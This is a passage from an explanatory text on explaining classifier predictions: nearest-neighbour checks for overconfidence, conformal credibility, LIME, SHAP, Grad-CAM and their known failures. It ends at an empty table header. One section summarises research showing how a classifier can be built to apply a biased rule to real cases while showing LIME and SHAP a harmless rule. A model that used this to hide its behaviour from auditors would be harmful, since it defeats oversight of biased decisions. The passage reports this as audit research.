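Keane and colleagues defend twin systems on the grounds that weighting by contributions makes the twin's predictions agree more closely with the network's, which they take as evidence that the twin has captured how the network decides. Agreement is weak evidence for that, because two very different procedures can give the same answers. The agreement also arises partly because the method tends to retrieve cases to which the network gives the same class. Similar contributions support the narrower claim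 that the network gives two pictures similar scores for that class, for similar reasons in its last layer. They don't show that the network chose the label because of the pictures retrieved.

ProtoPNet has a stronger claim to show how the model classified an image, because the comparisons it displays are part of the calculation. Chen and colleagues make this their main contrast with post-hoc explanations. But this is true only of the last steps. An ordinary deep network still produces the features, and nothing guarantees that features which are close together represent parts that look alike to people. The explanation "this looks like that" may therefore be false even when the reported similarity score, such as 3.954, is correct.

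Dodge's practical objection applies to all of these methods. The program needs some or all of the training data, and users need permission to see it. A hospital that buys a classifier may have neither, because the most informative case could be another patient's scan.

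## How can past cases expose an overconfident prediction?

A single case chosen to support a prediction can make a wrong answer look convincing. A safer approach is to retrieve the training cases most similar to the input, whatever their labels, and count how many belong to the predicted class. If a classifier is 98% confident that a picture shows a bear, but only three of the ten most similar training pictures show bears, the training data give little support for that confidence. The user can look at the ten pictures and judge the evidence.

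As in twin systems, the program normally compares the network's internal features rather than pixels. *NObSP* (2026) defines a simple score for the result, neighbourhood class purity:

purity = (number of the K nearest neighbours whose label is the predicted class) / K

A purity near 1 means that the neighbours support the prediction. High softmax confidence with low purity is a sign of possible overconfidence.

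Purity doesn't measure distance. The ten nearest training pictures to a meerkat might all show bears, giving a purity of 1, even if none of them is close. The program therefore also needs to compare the distances with the usual distances for familiar pictures. Mixed labels suggest that the input is near a class boundary, and large distances suggest that the training set contained nothing like it.

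Neighbours from the training set can also make a prediction look more reliable than it is. A network that classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly tends to group them by class in its last layer, so a new picture that it classifies as a bear will usually have bears as its neighbours there, even if the prediction is wrong. Searching earlier layers or using cases kept out of training reduces this problem.

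### Deep k-nearest neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, search every layer. Their method needs a trained network, its training images and a calibration set of labelled images that played no part in training. It works as follows:

1. Pass every training image through the network and store the output of each layer.
2. Pass the new input through the network. At each layer, find the k training images with the most similar outputs and collect their labels.
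3. For each possible label, count the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label. This count is the label's nonconformity.
4. Compute the nonconformity of every calibration image with its correct label.
5. For each possible label of the new input, find the share of calibration images whose nonconformity is at least as high. This share is the label's p-value.
6. Predict the label with the highest p-value.

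The method then reports two numbers:

credibility = highest p-value

confidence = 1 − second-highest p-value

This confidence comes from conformal prediction, a statistical framework that measures how unusual a labelled case is compared with earlier ones. It differs from softmax confidence, so "conformal confidence" is a clearer name.

Suppose a three-layer network classifies 43 types of traffic sign, and k is 5, which gives 15 neighbours. Four neighbours are stop signs, two are no-entry signs, and the other nine all have different labels. The calibration set has 200 images.

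| Label | Neighbours with this label | Nonconformity | Calibration images at least as nonconforming | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4 | 11 | 6 | 0.03 |
| No entry | 2 | 13 | 2 | 0.01 |
| Any other | 0 or 1 | 14 or 15 | 2 at most | 0.01 at most |

The method predicts "stop" with a credibility of 0.03 and a conformal confidence of 0.99. Credibility is low because only 3% of the calibration images had as little support for their correct labels as this input has for "stop". Conformal confidence is still high because every other label has even less support. The input might be a damaged sign, a type of sign missing from the training data, or no sign at all.

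Softmax probabilities can't represent this combination because they must add up to one, whereas all the p-values can be low at once. If the network's softmax confidence in "stop" were also 0.99, the match would be a coincidence.

If a user rejected every prediction with a credibility of 0.03 or less, they would also reject up to about 3% of ordinary, familiar images. The credibility is not the probability that the prediction is right.

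Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, using 75 neighbours per layer. Its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the original networks' accuracy. The researchers then gave the digit and house-number networks images unlike their training data.

| Network trained on | Unfamiliar images | Mean softmax confidence | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
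| Handwritten digits | Printed letters | 33% | 6% |
| Handwritten digits | Digits rotated by 45° | 31% | 9% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 52% | 15% |
| House numbers | House numbers rotated by 45° | 33% | 18% |

These averages may make credibility look better than it is, because credibility is often low on familiar images too. On ordinary house numbers, softmax confidence was almost always above 0.8, while credibility was spread over the whole range. A fairer test would measure how well each score separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

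Searching the early layers helped with some adversarial examples. After one standard attack on the digits, the network classified only 0.7% of the altered images correctly, while the neighbour method classified 94.4% correctly because many neighbours in the early layers still belonged to the original class. Against another attack, the neighbour method classified only 16.8% correctly. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, later designed an attack on the neighbour method and found that credibility scores could not be used to detect it without significantly reducing accuracy on clean images.

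### Local accuracy

The labels of neighbouring cases don't show how well the classifier handled those cases. Olsson, Gillblad and colleagues, in *Explaining Probabilistic Fault Diagnosis and Classification using Case-based Reasoning*, proposed an earlier and simpler way to measure this. The program retrieves the most similar past cases, runs the classifier on each and calculates the share it gets right. Users see this local accuracy and the retrieved cases alongside the prediction.

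Olsson and colleagues tried the idea on more than 1,900 records of faults in steel plates, using a simple linear classifier that was right just over 70% of the time. They treated two cases as similar if the classifier gave them similar class probabilities. For one fault, the classifier predicted "other faults" with a probability of 73.4%, but it had been right on only one of the ten most similar cases. It had also predicted "other faults" for the five closest cases, with probabilities between 49% and 86%, and was wrong on all five. The new prediction was wrong too.

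"The model was right on one of the ten most similar cases" is easy to understand, but ten cases give only a rough estimate of accuracy. A classifier with a true accuracy of 50% on such cases would get three or fewer out of ten right about 17% of the time. Olsson and colleagues measured the average squared difference between local accuracy and the actual result, counting a correct prediction as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The best version scored 0.166, while always reporting the overall accuracy of about 70% would score about 0.21, so local accuracy added some information.

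They tested only tabular data and left the choice of a cutoff to future work. With a deep network, the past cases would have to come from outside the training set. Otherwise the network would get nearly all of them right, and local accuracy would be close to 100% everywhere.

### Using the neighbours' predictions

A hospital could send every prediction above a fixed level of uncertainty to a doctor. Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025), in *Proximity-Based Evidence Retrieval for Uncertainty-Aware Neural Networks*, instead let similar cases help to decide which predictions need review:

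1. Keep 15% of the labelled images out of training as an evidence set.
2. Classify each image many times, switching off different random parts of the network. For each class, take a cautious estimate of its probability, the 10th percentile of the results. This is the belief in that class, and whatever remains of the total of 1 counts as undecided.
3. Retrieve the three evidence images closest to the new image, using features from a large pretrained network.
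4. Combine the three sets of beliefs.
5. Accept the prediction if the new image and its neighbours favour the same class and both beliefs reach a minimum. Otherwise, flag it for review.

Step 4 uses Dempster's rule, which strengthens beliefs that agree and discards contradictions. Suppose one neighbour has beliefs of 0.7 in "cat" and 0.1 in "dog", with 0.2 undecided, and another has 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Support for "cat" comes from both neighbours favouring it (0.7 × 0.6) or from one favouring it while the other is undecided (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6), which totals 0.68. The same calculation gives 0.08 for "dog", and 0.04 remains undecided. The other 0.20 comes from one neighbour favouring "cat" while the other favours "dog", so the rule drops it and divides the rest by 0.80. The belief in "cat" becomes 0.85, higher than either neighbour's alone.

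Gharoun and colleagues compared this rule with seven fixed thresholds on entropy, the uncertainty measure that CLUE also uses. The table gives average counts per 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images over 20 runs. Of the seven thresholds, it uses the one that best balanced accepting correct predictions and flagging errors. BiT is a convolutional network and ViT is a vision transformer.

| Features and rule | Errors accepted | Errors flagged | Correct predictions accepted | Correct predictions flagged |
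|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, retrieved cases | 104 | 713 | 6,606 | 1,577 |
| BiT, fixed threshold | 121 | 688 | 6,555 | 1,636 |
| ViT, retrieved cases | 38 | 341 | 7,709 | 912 |
| ViT, fixed threshold | 44 | 336 | 7,635 | 984 |

The retrieved cases gave slightly better results in every column, but they still missed 12.7% of the errors with BiT and 10.0% with ViT, compared with 15.0% and 11.6% for the fixed thresholds. These gaps are only a little larger than the typical variation between runs, about 1.4 points. A stricter fixed threshold also reduced the accepted errors with BiT to 46, but it flagged 2,504 correct predictions.

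The advantage was clearer on CIFAR-100. With BiT, using the retrieved cases to decide which predictions to accept let through 3,351 correct predictions and 182 errors. A fixed threshold let through fewer correct predictions (3,176) and more errors (257).

The evidence from the neighbours varies from image to image, but the minimum belief in step 5 is fixed at 0.3 for BiT and 0.6 for ViT on CIFAR-10. It is therefore only partly accurate to describe the neighbours' combined belief as a threshold for each image, as Gharoun and colleagues do.

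A more serious weakness is that the rule uses the network's predictions for the evidence images and ignores their true labels. If the network misclassified all three neighbours in the same way as the new image, their agreement would count as support. Local accuracy would then be zero, which would reveal the problem. Gharoun and colleagues suggest that future work could add the true labels through conformal prediction.

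### When the features contain the mistake

Gharoun and colleagues show one confident error that the true labels of the retrieved images would not have exposed. The network classified a lion as a fox, and all three retrieved images really were foxes. The features had placed the lion among foxes, so a search based on those features could only return images that supported the error.

In the extreme case, called feature collapse, a network gives unfamiliar and familiar inputs the same features. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) explains that a model that relies on these features will then be highly confident about both. One remedy is to limit, during training, how much the features can stretch or compress differences between inputs. In a test in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), the features of unfamiliar and familiar inputs overlapped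 in an ordinary network but not in one trained with these limits.

Separating unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones does not reveal which familiar-looking inputs the classifier gets wrong. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) cites extensive experiments in which the density of training examples around an input was not enough to indicate whether the prediction was correct.

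In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) found the same weakness with a simple distance measure on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The distance from an image's features to the average for its predicted class separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.923 for softmax confidence. Combining distance with softmax confidence and entropy gave 0.881, so adding distance made the score worse. The 5,000 predictions ranked most reliable included 8 errors when ranked by entropy and 48 when ranked by distance. Gogulapati used a single training run and did not test nearest neighbours. Shin and Kim had better results with Canary, which uses a similar distance.

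Another remedy is to search for neighbours in a different model's features. Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, accept an ImageNet classifier's prediction only if enough training images are close to the input in a separate network's features. They measured the gain in accuracy on a scale from 0 (no improvement over accepting every prediction) to 1 (every accepted prediction is right). For one classifier, the gain on held-out photographs was 0.449 with features from DINOv2, which learned from 142 million unlabelled images, and 0.194 with features from MobileNet-V2, a small network trained on ImageNet labels. The choice of features matters, but none of the separate networks was the classifier itself, so these results don't show how much a second model's features improve on the classifier's own.

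In *CBR Confidence as a Basis for Confidence in Black Box Systems*, Gates, Kisby and Leake (2019) used an independent case-based system as a "second opinion" on a neural network. They tested it on four tabular datasets with numerical predictions. The case-based system's confidence in its own answer had almost no relation to the network's error on all but one dataset. A weighted score based mostly on the difference between the two systems' answers worked better. Disagreement with an independent system may therefore be a more useful warning than that system's confidence.

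### When the labels are wrong

One mislabelled neighbour may cast doubt on a correct prediction, and a group of them may support a wrong one. A bad label makes little difference among 75 neighbours but is a third of the evidence when there are three. Gharoun and colleagues' decision rule avoids this problem by ignoring the evidence images' labels, but that leaves it exposed to the network's own mistakes.

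The neighbours can also help find wrong labels. Papernot and McDaniel searched their test sets for images where the method predicted, with high credibility, a label other than the recorded one. They found a handwritten 4 labelled as a 9 and a house number 5 labelled as a 1. In two other house-number pictures, the recorded label belonged to a partly visible digit to the left of the central one. They found no wrong labels among the traffic signs. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) reports that calibrating a model first makes such searches more effective.

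A person still has to look at the images, because a credible prediction that contradicts the label may also be a confident error.

### When the neighbours share a shortcut

If the network relies on a shortcut, its features tend to group images by that shortcut. In Delzer and Bender's watermarked photographs, 98% of smiling faces had a bold watermark. An unsmiling face with a bold watermark would probably have other boldly watermarked faces as its neighbours, nearly all labelled "smiling". Purity would be close to 1, so the wrong prediction would pass the check.

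A person may notice what the neighbours have in common even when their labels match the prediction. Papernot and McDaniel examined a photograph that earlier researchers had used to study racial bias. It showed Barack Obama throwing an American football, and an ImageNet classifier had labelled it "basketball". The ten nearest training images in the predicted class showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball in the air. When they cropped the ball out, the prediction changed to "racket", and the new neighbours all showed white tennis players against green backgrounds, often in white clothes.

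The cropping suggests that the ball contributed to the first prediction, but it doesn't rule out that skin colour did too. The retrieved pictures only suggested which feature to test, and the evidence came from editing the photograph. Papernot and McDaniel propose removing ambiguous training images or adding new ones to break such links, but they did not test this.

### When similar cases are rare

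A rare class may have too few training images to provide enough neighbours. If it has 20 images and the method retrieves 75 neighbours per layer, at least 55 will have other labels. Even a correct prediction could then have low credibility, since the calibration images come mostly from common classes. Retrieving fewer neighbours would help, and Gharoun and colleagues found that three worked about as well as 50. But their datasets had equal numbers of images in every class, so this result may not hold for rare classes.

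Sparse data also make the original confidence less reliable. Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, tested 504 ImageNet models. For each model, they compared images far from their ten nearest neighbours with images close to theirs, matching the two groups for confidence. In over 80% of the models, accuracy differed significantly between the groups, and was generally lower for the isolated images. Temperature scaling made no noticeable difference to this gap.

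An ordinary calibration test can miss this problem. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7. Half the images are isolated, and the model is right on 50% of those and 90% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but the error is 0.2 when measured separately in each group.

ProCal corrects each prediction's confidence using its original value and the case's distance from its neighbours. For example, if predictions with a confidence of 0.9 and distant neighbours are right only 60% of the time, ProCal lowers their confidence towards 0.6. It improved calibration consistently, including on two datasets with many rare classes. *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (2025) supports this approach with a proof that calibrating a model separately in each region of the data limits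 the bias against isolated cases.

These corrections still need labelled examples from the sparse regions. A hospital with two confirmed cases of a disease can show both to a doctor, but two cases are too few to estimate how often the classifier is right about that disease.

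## What do SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM show, and what do they miss?

A doctor who has no suitable past cases can still get a heat map, because most heat-map methods need little more than the picture and the trained classifier. Three of the best known are LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM. All three are post-hoc methods, so they work after the classifier has made its prediction. They give each region of the picture a number, and a program turns the numbers into colours. One picture they could explain is the meerkat that a classifier of apes and bears labelled "bear" with a confidence of 0.98.

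### LIME: a linear fit to hidden patches

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It needs only the classifier's outputs and works as follows:

1. Divide the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies of the picture, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
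3. Run the classifier on every copy.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's confidence from which patches are visible.
5. Highlight the patches with the largest positive weights.

The fit minimises

sum over copies of closeness × (f(copy) − g(copy))² + penalty for using many patches

where g(copy) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_M z_M

Here f is the classifier's confidence in the class, and zᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is grey. Closeness is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, so copies with few hidden patches count most.

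A real picture has dozens of patches, but three large regions are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the classifier gives these confidences to the eight possible versions of the meerkat picture.

| Visible regions | Confidence in "bear" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Head | 0.50 |
| Body | 0.80 |
| Background | 0.74 |
| Head and body | 0.86 |
| Head and background | 0.80 |
| Body and background | 0.98 |
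| All three | 0.98 |

If all eight versions count equally and there is no penalty, the best fit has a constant of 0.515 and weights of 0.03 for the head, 0.27 for the body and 0.21 for the background. LIME would highlight the body, then the background. The fit gives 0.515 + 0.51 = 1.025 for the whole picture, which is impossible for a probability. A straight-line fit can't reproduce the classifier exactly when the effect of one region depends on which others are visible.

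Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest measuring the error of the fit and showing it to the user. They also point out that hiding patches can't explain some behaviour. For example, if a classifier labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, no single patch is responsible.

### SHAP: dividing up the confidence

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from a problem in game theory: how to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. The standard solution is the Shapley value. One adds the players in every possible order, records how much each player adds on arrival, and averages. SHAP treats the regions of a picture as players and the classifier's output as the winnings:

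value of region i = sum over sets S without i of [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

M is the number of regions, |S| is the number of regions in the set S, and f(S) is the output when only those regions are visible. The factorials give the share of orderings of the regions in which exactly the regions in S come before region i.

The three regions of the meerkat image can be added in six orders. The background comes first in two of them and adds 0.24, from 0.50 to 0.74. It comes second in two more, adding 0.30 after the head and 0.18 after the body. In the remaining two it comes last and adds 0.12. Its average contribution is (0.24 + 0.24 + 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.12 + 0.12) / 6 = 0.20. The same calculation gives 0.26 for the body and 0.02 for the head.

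The base value, which is the output with nothing visible, is 0.50. Adding the regions' values to it gives the model's output exactly: 0.50 + 0.02 + 0.26 + 0.20 = 0.98. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions for which three things hold: the values add up to the output, missing features get zero, and a region's value never falls when a change to the model increases or preserves that region's contribution in every combination.

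Fifteen regions have 32,768 combinations, and 30 have about a billion, so SHAP has to approximate. One version, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model as LIME does, but forces it to match the classifier when all regions are hidden and when all are visible. It drops LIME's penalty and weights each other combination by

(M − 1) / (number of combinations with s visible regions × s × (M − s))

where s is the number of visible regions. With 15 regions, a version with one visible region has a weight of 0.067, and a version with seven has a weight of 0.00004. Versions with almost everything or almost nothing hidden therefore count most.

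SHAP also has to fill the hidden regions with something. In principle, it averages the classifier's output over plausible contents, given what remains visible. In practice, implementations usually treat the regions as independent, so they may fill the space behind a meerkat with part of an unrelated picture.

### Grad-CAM: weighting the features of one layer

LIME and SHAP run the classifier on many altered pictures. Grad-CAM runs it once on the original and then uses its internal features and gradients. The method comes from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. It uses the last layer in which the network still represents the picture as a grid, which in VGG-16, an older network, has 14 by 14 cells. Each feature has its own map over this grid, showing how strongly the feature responds in each cell. Grad-CAM combines the maps:

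weight of feature k = average over cells of the rate at which the class score changes with feature k in that cell

heat map = ReLU(sum over k of weight of feature k × map of feature k)

Suppose the grid has only four cells and the network has two features. The first has activations of 4, 0, 1 and 0 and a weight of 0.5 for "bear". The second has activations of 0, 2, 0 and 3 and a weight of −0.2. The weighted sums for the four cells are 2, −0.4, 0.5 and −0.6. The ReLU replaces the negative numbers with zero, so the heat map is 2, 0, 0.5 and 0. The program then enlarges this grid to the size of the photograph, which is why Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs.

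The numbers in the three heat maps have different meanings, and each depends on a choice that the colours don't show.

| Method | Meaning of a region's number | Main choice it depends on | Access to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weight in a linear fit | How the program cuts and hides the patches | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Average gain when the region is added | The baseline that replaces hidden regions | Outputs |
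| Grad-CAM | Weighted activation | The layer | Features and gradients |

The baseline can matter a great deal. If the program filled the hidden regions of the meerkat picture with forest, and the classifier gave that forest a 0.90 chance of being a bear, only 0.08 would be left to divide among the three regions. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps from earlier layers distinguish much less well between classes.

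### The wolf and the husky

The best-known evidence that heat maps are useful is an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues in which LIME exposed a classifier's shortcut. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

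They then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. The other two were a husky on snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations for the same pictures.

| | Before LIME | After LIME |
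|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This large change shows that a heat map can lead people to a shortcut they had missed. But the conditions made this shortcut easy to find. It was visible, covered a separate part of the picture and had a familiar name. The classifier got two of the ten pictures wrong in ways that pointed to it, and nearly half the students had thought of snow without help. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures a second time without LIME.

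Selvaraju and colleagues give a more natural example. They trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures for each from an image search engine. The network classified only 82% of a test set correctly, and Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. They suspected that the network was using gender, and found that 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of pictures the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%.

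### Why a heat map says little about confidence

The Grad-CAM maps of doctors and nurses highlighted the face, and the researchers had to infer that the network was using gender. It could equally have been using age, expression, glasses or skin colour. Likewise, if the meerkat's body is highlighted, the classifier may have used the fur's colour, its texture or the animal's posture. A counterfactual image that only darkened the fur would help separate these possibilities.

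A sensible-looking heat map can also accompany a wrong prediction. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a network labelled an acoustic guitar "electric guitar", and LIME highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have. They regard this understandable mistake as a reason to trust the network more. Selvaraju and colleagues similarly found that many of VGG-16's mistakes looked reasonable once Grad-CAM had marked the relevant part of the picture. Such maps help developers understand errors, but they may also make errors harder to spot by increasing people's trust in wrong answers.

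Grad-CAM maps for a class can look almost the same even when the network's confidence in that class differs greatly. Selvaraju and colleagues invisibly altered a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog until VGG-16 was more than 99.99% confident that it showed an airliner. The network's confidence in "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, but the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues present this as robustness to adversarial examples, and it is useful for locating objects. But a person who saw only that map could not have known that the network had almost no confidence in "boxer".

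Grad-CAM computes its map from the score for one class before softmax, and programs normally rescale the map so that its highest value gets the brightest colour. If every class score doubles, the weights and the map double too, and rescaling removes the difference. For the same reason, temperature scaling leaves a rescaled Grad-CAM map unchanged, however much it corrects the network's confidence.

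SHAP values preserve the size of the output, because they add up to the confidence minus the base value. But they don't help detect overconfidence either. In the meerkat example, they divide up the difference between 0.98 and the base value, but don't show whether a confidence of 0.98 is justified.

The SHAP values also don't show what would change the prediction. The body has the highest value, 0.26, but hiding it lowers the confidence only to 0.80, and the label stays "bear". Hiding the background or the head doesn't change the label either. Selvaraju and colleagues offer a variant of Grad-CAM that reverses the sign of the gradients to mark regions that count against the class. They call the result a counterfactual explanation. It suggests where to change the image, but it doesn't include an altered image or test whether the change would be enough to change the label.

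### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

A heat map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests for this. ("Saliency map" is another name for a heat map of this kind.)

The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, from the last layer back to the first. A heat map that explains what the network has learned should then change substantially. The second test trains a new network on the same pictures with shuffled labels. This network can memorise the labels but can't learn any real connection between pictures and classes, so its heat maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

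Guided Backprop, which passes only positive gradients back through the network's ReLUs, failed because its maps barely changed when the weights were random. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without using a classifier. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map to add detail, also failed, while plain gradients passed.

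Grad-CAM largely passed. Its maps changed as the researchers randomised the weights, and became more disconnected after training on shuffled labels. However, the maps stayed very similar to the originals when measured by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the visual structure of two images and is 1 when they are identical. This may be partly because Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth.

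Integrated Gradients, a method related to SHAP, multiplies each pixel's difference from a baseline, often a black picture, by the average gradient along the path from the baseline to the image. After randomisation, the signs of its values bore almost no relation to the original ones, but the map still showed the shape of the bird in the photograph. That shape comes from the pixel values. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero and a bright one can get a large value, whatever the network has learned.

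Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later tested a version of SHAP designed for neural networks and found that its maps changed when the model's weights were randomized.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much the tests prove, arguing that their results depend on the pictures. If a photograph contains one central object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of that object. The paper instead uses pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, where the label depends on only one of them. On these pictures, Guided Backprop highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps for the trained network clearly differed from those for a random one.

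This reply weakens the case against Guided Backprop but adds little support for Grad-CAM. Passing the test shows that a map depends on the network in some way, but the marked region may still not be what produced the prediction.

### Hiding a bias from LIME and SHAP

Most of the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP use don't look like real data. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this by building a classifier that applies a biased rule to real cases and a harmless rule to inputs that look altered. LIME and SHAP then mostly describe the harmless rule, while the classifier still makes biased decisions about real people.

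One test used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and measured how often each feature ranked among the three most important. The demonstration is a serious problem for anyone using these explanations to audit a company that controls the model. *SHLIME* (2025) is one attempt at a defence.

The attack doesn't carry over directly to Grad-CAM, which doesn't use altered copies. But Adebayo and colleagues cite two earlier papers that manipulated other heat maps.

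A classifier that was not built to deceive can have a milder form of the same problem. A photograph with half its patches greyed out is an out-of-distribution input, and a network's confidence on such inputs can be badly wrong. If a network associated large grey areas with elephants, LIME's weights for "elephant" would partly reflect the greyed-out patches, and the user could not tell this from the finished map.

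### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a class of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, users can't safely infer from a positive value that increasing the feature would raise the output, or from a zero that the feature doesn't matter. Many users make both inferences.

These methods are complete, meaning that the values add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline. They are also linear, which means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the value it would have on its own.

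A model with one feature shows the difficulty. Completeness alone determines the feature's attribution, which is the output minus the average output. If the output is 7 and the average is 5, the attribution is 2, whether the output would rise or fall as the feature increases from its current level, because the calculation doesn't use the slope at that point.

An example that Lundberg and Lee used to support SHAP has the same problem. A sickness score is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, the fever adds 5 if it is counted first and −3 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1, and so is the cough's. Lundberg and Lee found that people divided the credit in much the same way. But curing the fever would raise the score from 2 to 5, so the fever's positive value, though a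 fair share of the credit, wrongly suggests that a cure would lower the score.

The main theorem concerns a user who has to choose between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near an input, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "it falls". Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the user gets each kind of model right, in the worst case. For any rule based only on the feature's value,

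specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss gets 0.5 for both, so no rule can guarantee a better result than guessing. The proof constructs a model with any chosen combination of local behaviour and value. It leaves the model unchanged near the input and adjusts it further away, where the baseline still affects the calculation. The only requirements are that the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood of the input and that the family of models includes simple piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks do.

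This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that SHAP fails on the networks people actually train. To test trained networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten for each dataset, took 20 test examples, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the network's output changed. They then checked whether the heat-map values could have predicted the change. On tabular data, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing, and simpler methods such as plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better. On images, every method they tested was close to guessing.

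The image result is less damaging than it sounds because the experiment treated single pixels as features, whereas people read heat maps by region and LIME normally works on patches. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of features, so the worst case also applies to regions, but their experiments don't show how often regions mislead in practice. Neither LIME nor Grad-CAM is complete in the sense the theorem requires, so it doesn't apply to them.

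*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that assigning values to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that assigning values to whole groups can succeed. To use groups in images, a network would have to learn which pixels belong together.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the classifier more directly. For example, a user who wants to know whether a watermark affects the prediction would change the watermark many times and record the output. A counterfactual image has the same advantage over a heat map, because it comes with the classifier's response to a changed picture.

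### Shortcuts that nobody has named

Ribeiro and colleagues knew that their classifier relied on snow, although their students did not. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the person inspecting the model does not know what to look for.

The researchers planted one of three shortcuts in the training pictures for a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The pictures were hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. A network counted as using the shortcut if adding it to a picture of another class changed the prediction to the shortcut's class more than 85% of the time. For a sound network, this had to happen less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class.

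The heat maps came from plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM were not tested, so the results apply to them only by analogy. The table gives the average SSIM between maps for the hand X-rays with the hospital tag. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

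| Maps compared | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged pictures, and an ideal map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on tagged pictures, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut and sound networks, both on untagged pictures | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The heat maps marked the tag when it was in the picture, but they tended to do so even when the network ignored it. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, the sound network's maps were closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the shortcut network's (0.71). A bright hospital tag in a heat map is therefore a reason to check for a shortcut, but it doesn't prove there is one.

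When the tag isn't in the picture, an inspector has little evidence that the network relies on it. Guided Backprop's maps were similar for the two networks. The other methods' maps differed, but an inspector normally has only one network and no sound version to compare it with. A heat map can mark a blurred region but can't show that the blur matters, and all four methods struggled with the blurred background even when the researchers knew what to look for.

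Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. About half had trained a model before. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, and others saw the training images that most influenced the prediction. A third group saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on concepts named in advance. A control group saw only the predictions. Half the conditions included a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

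| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
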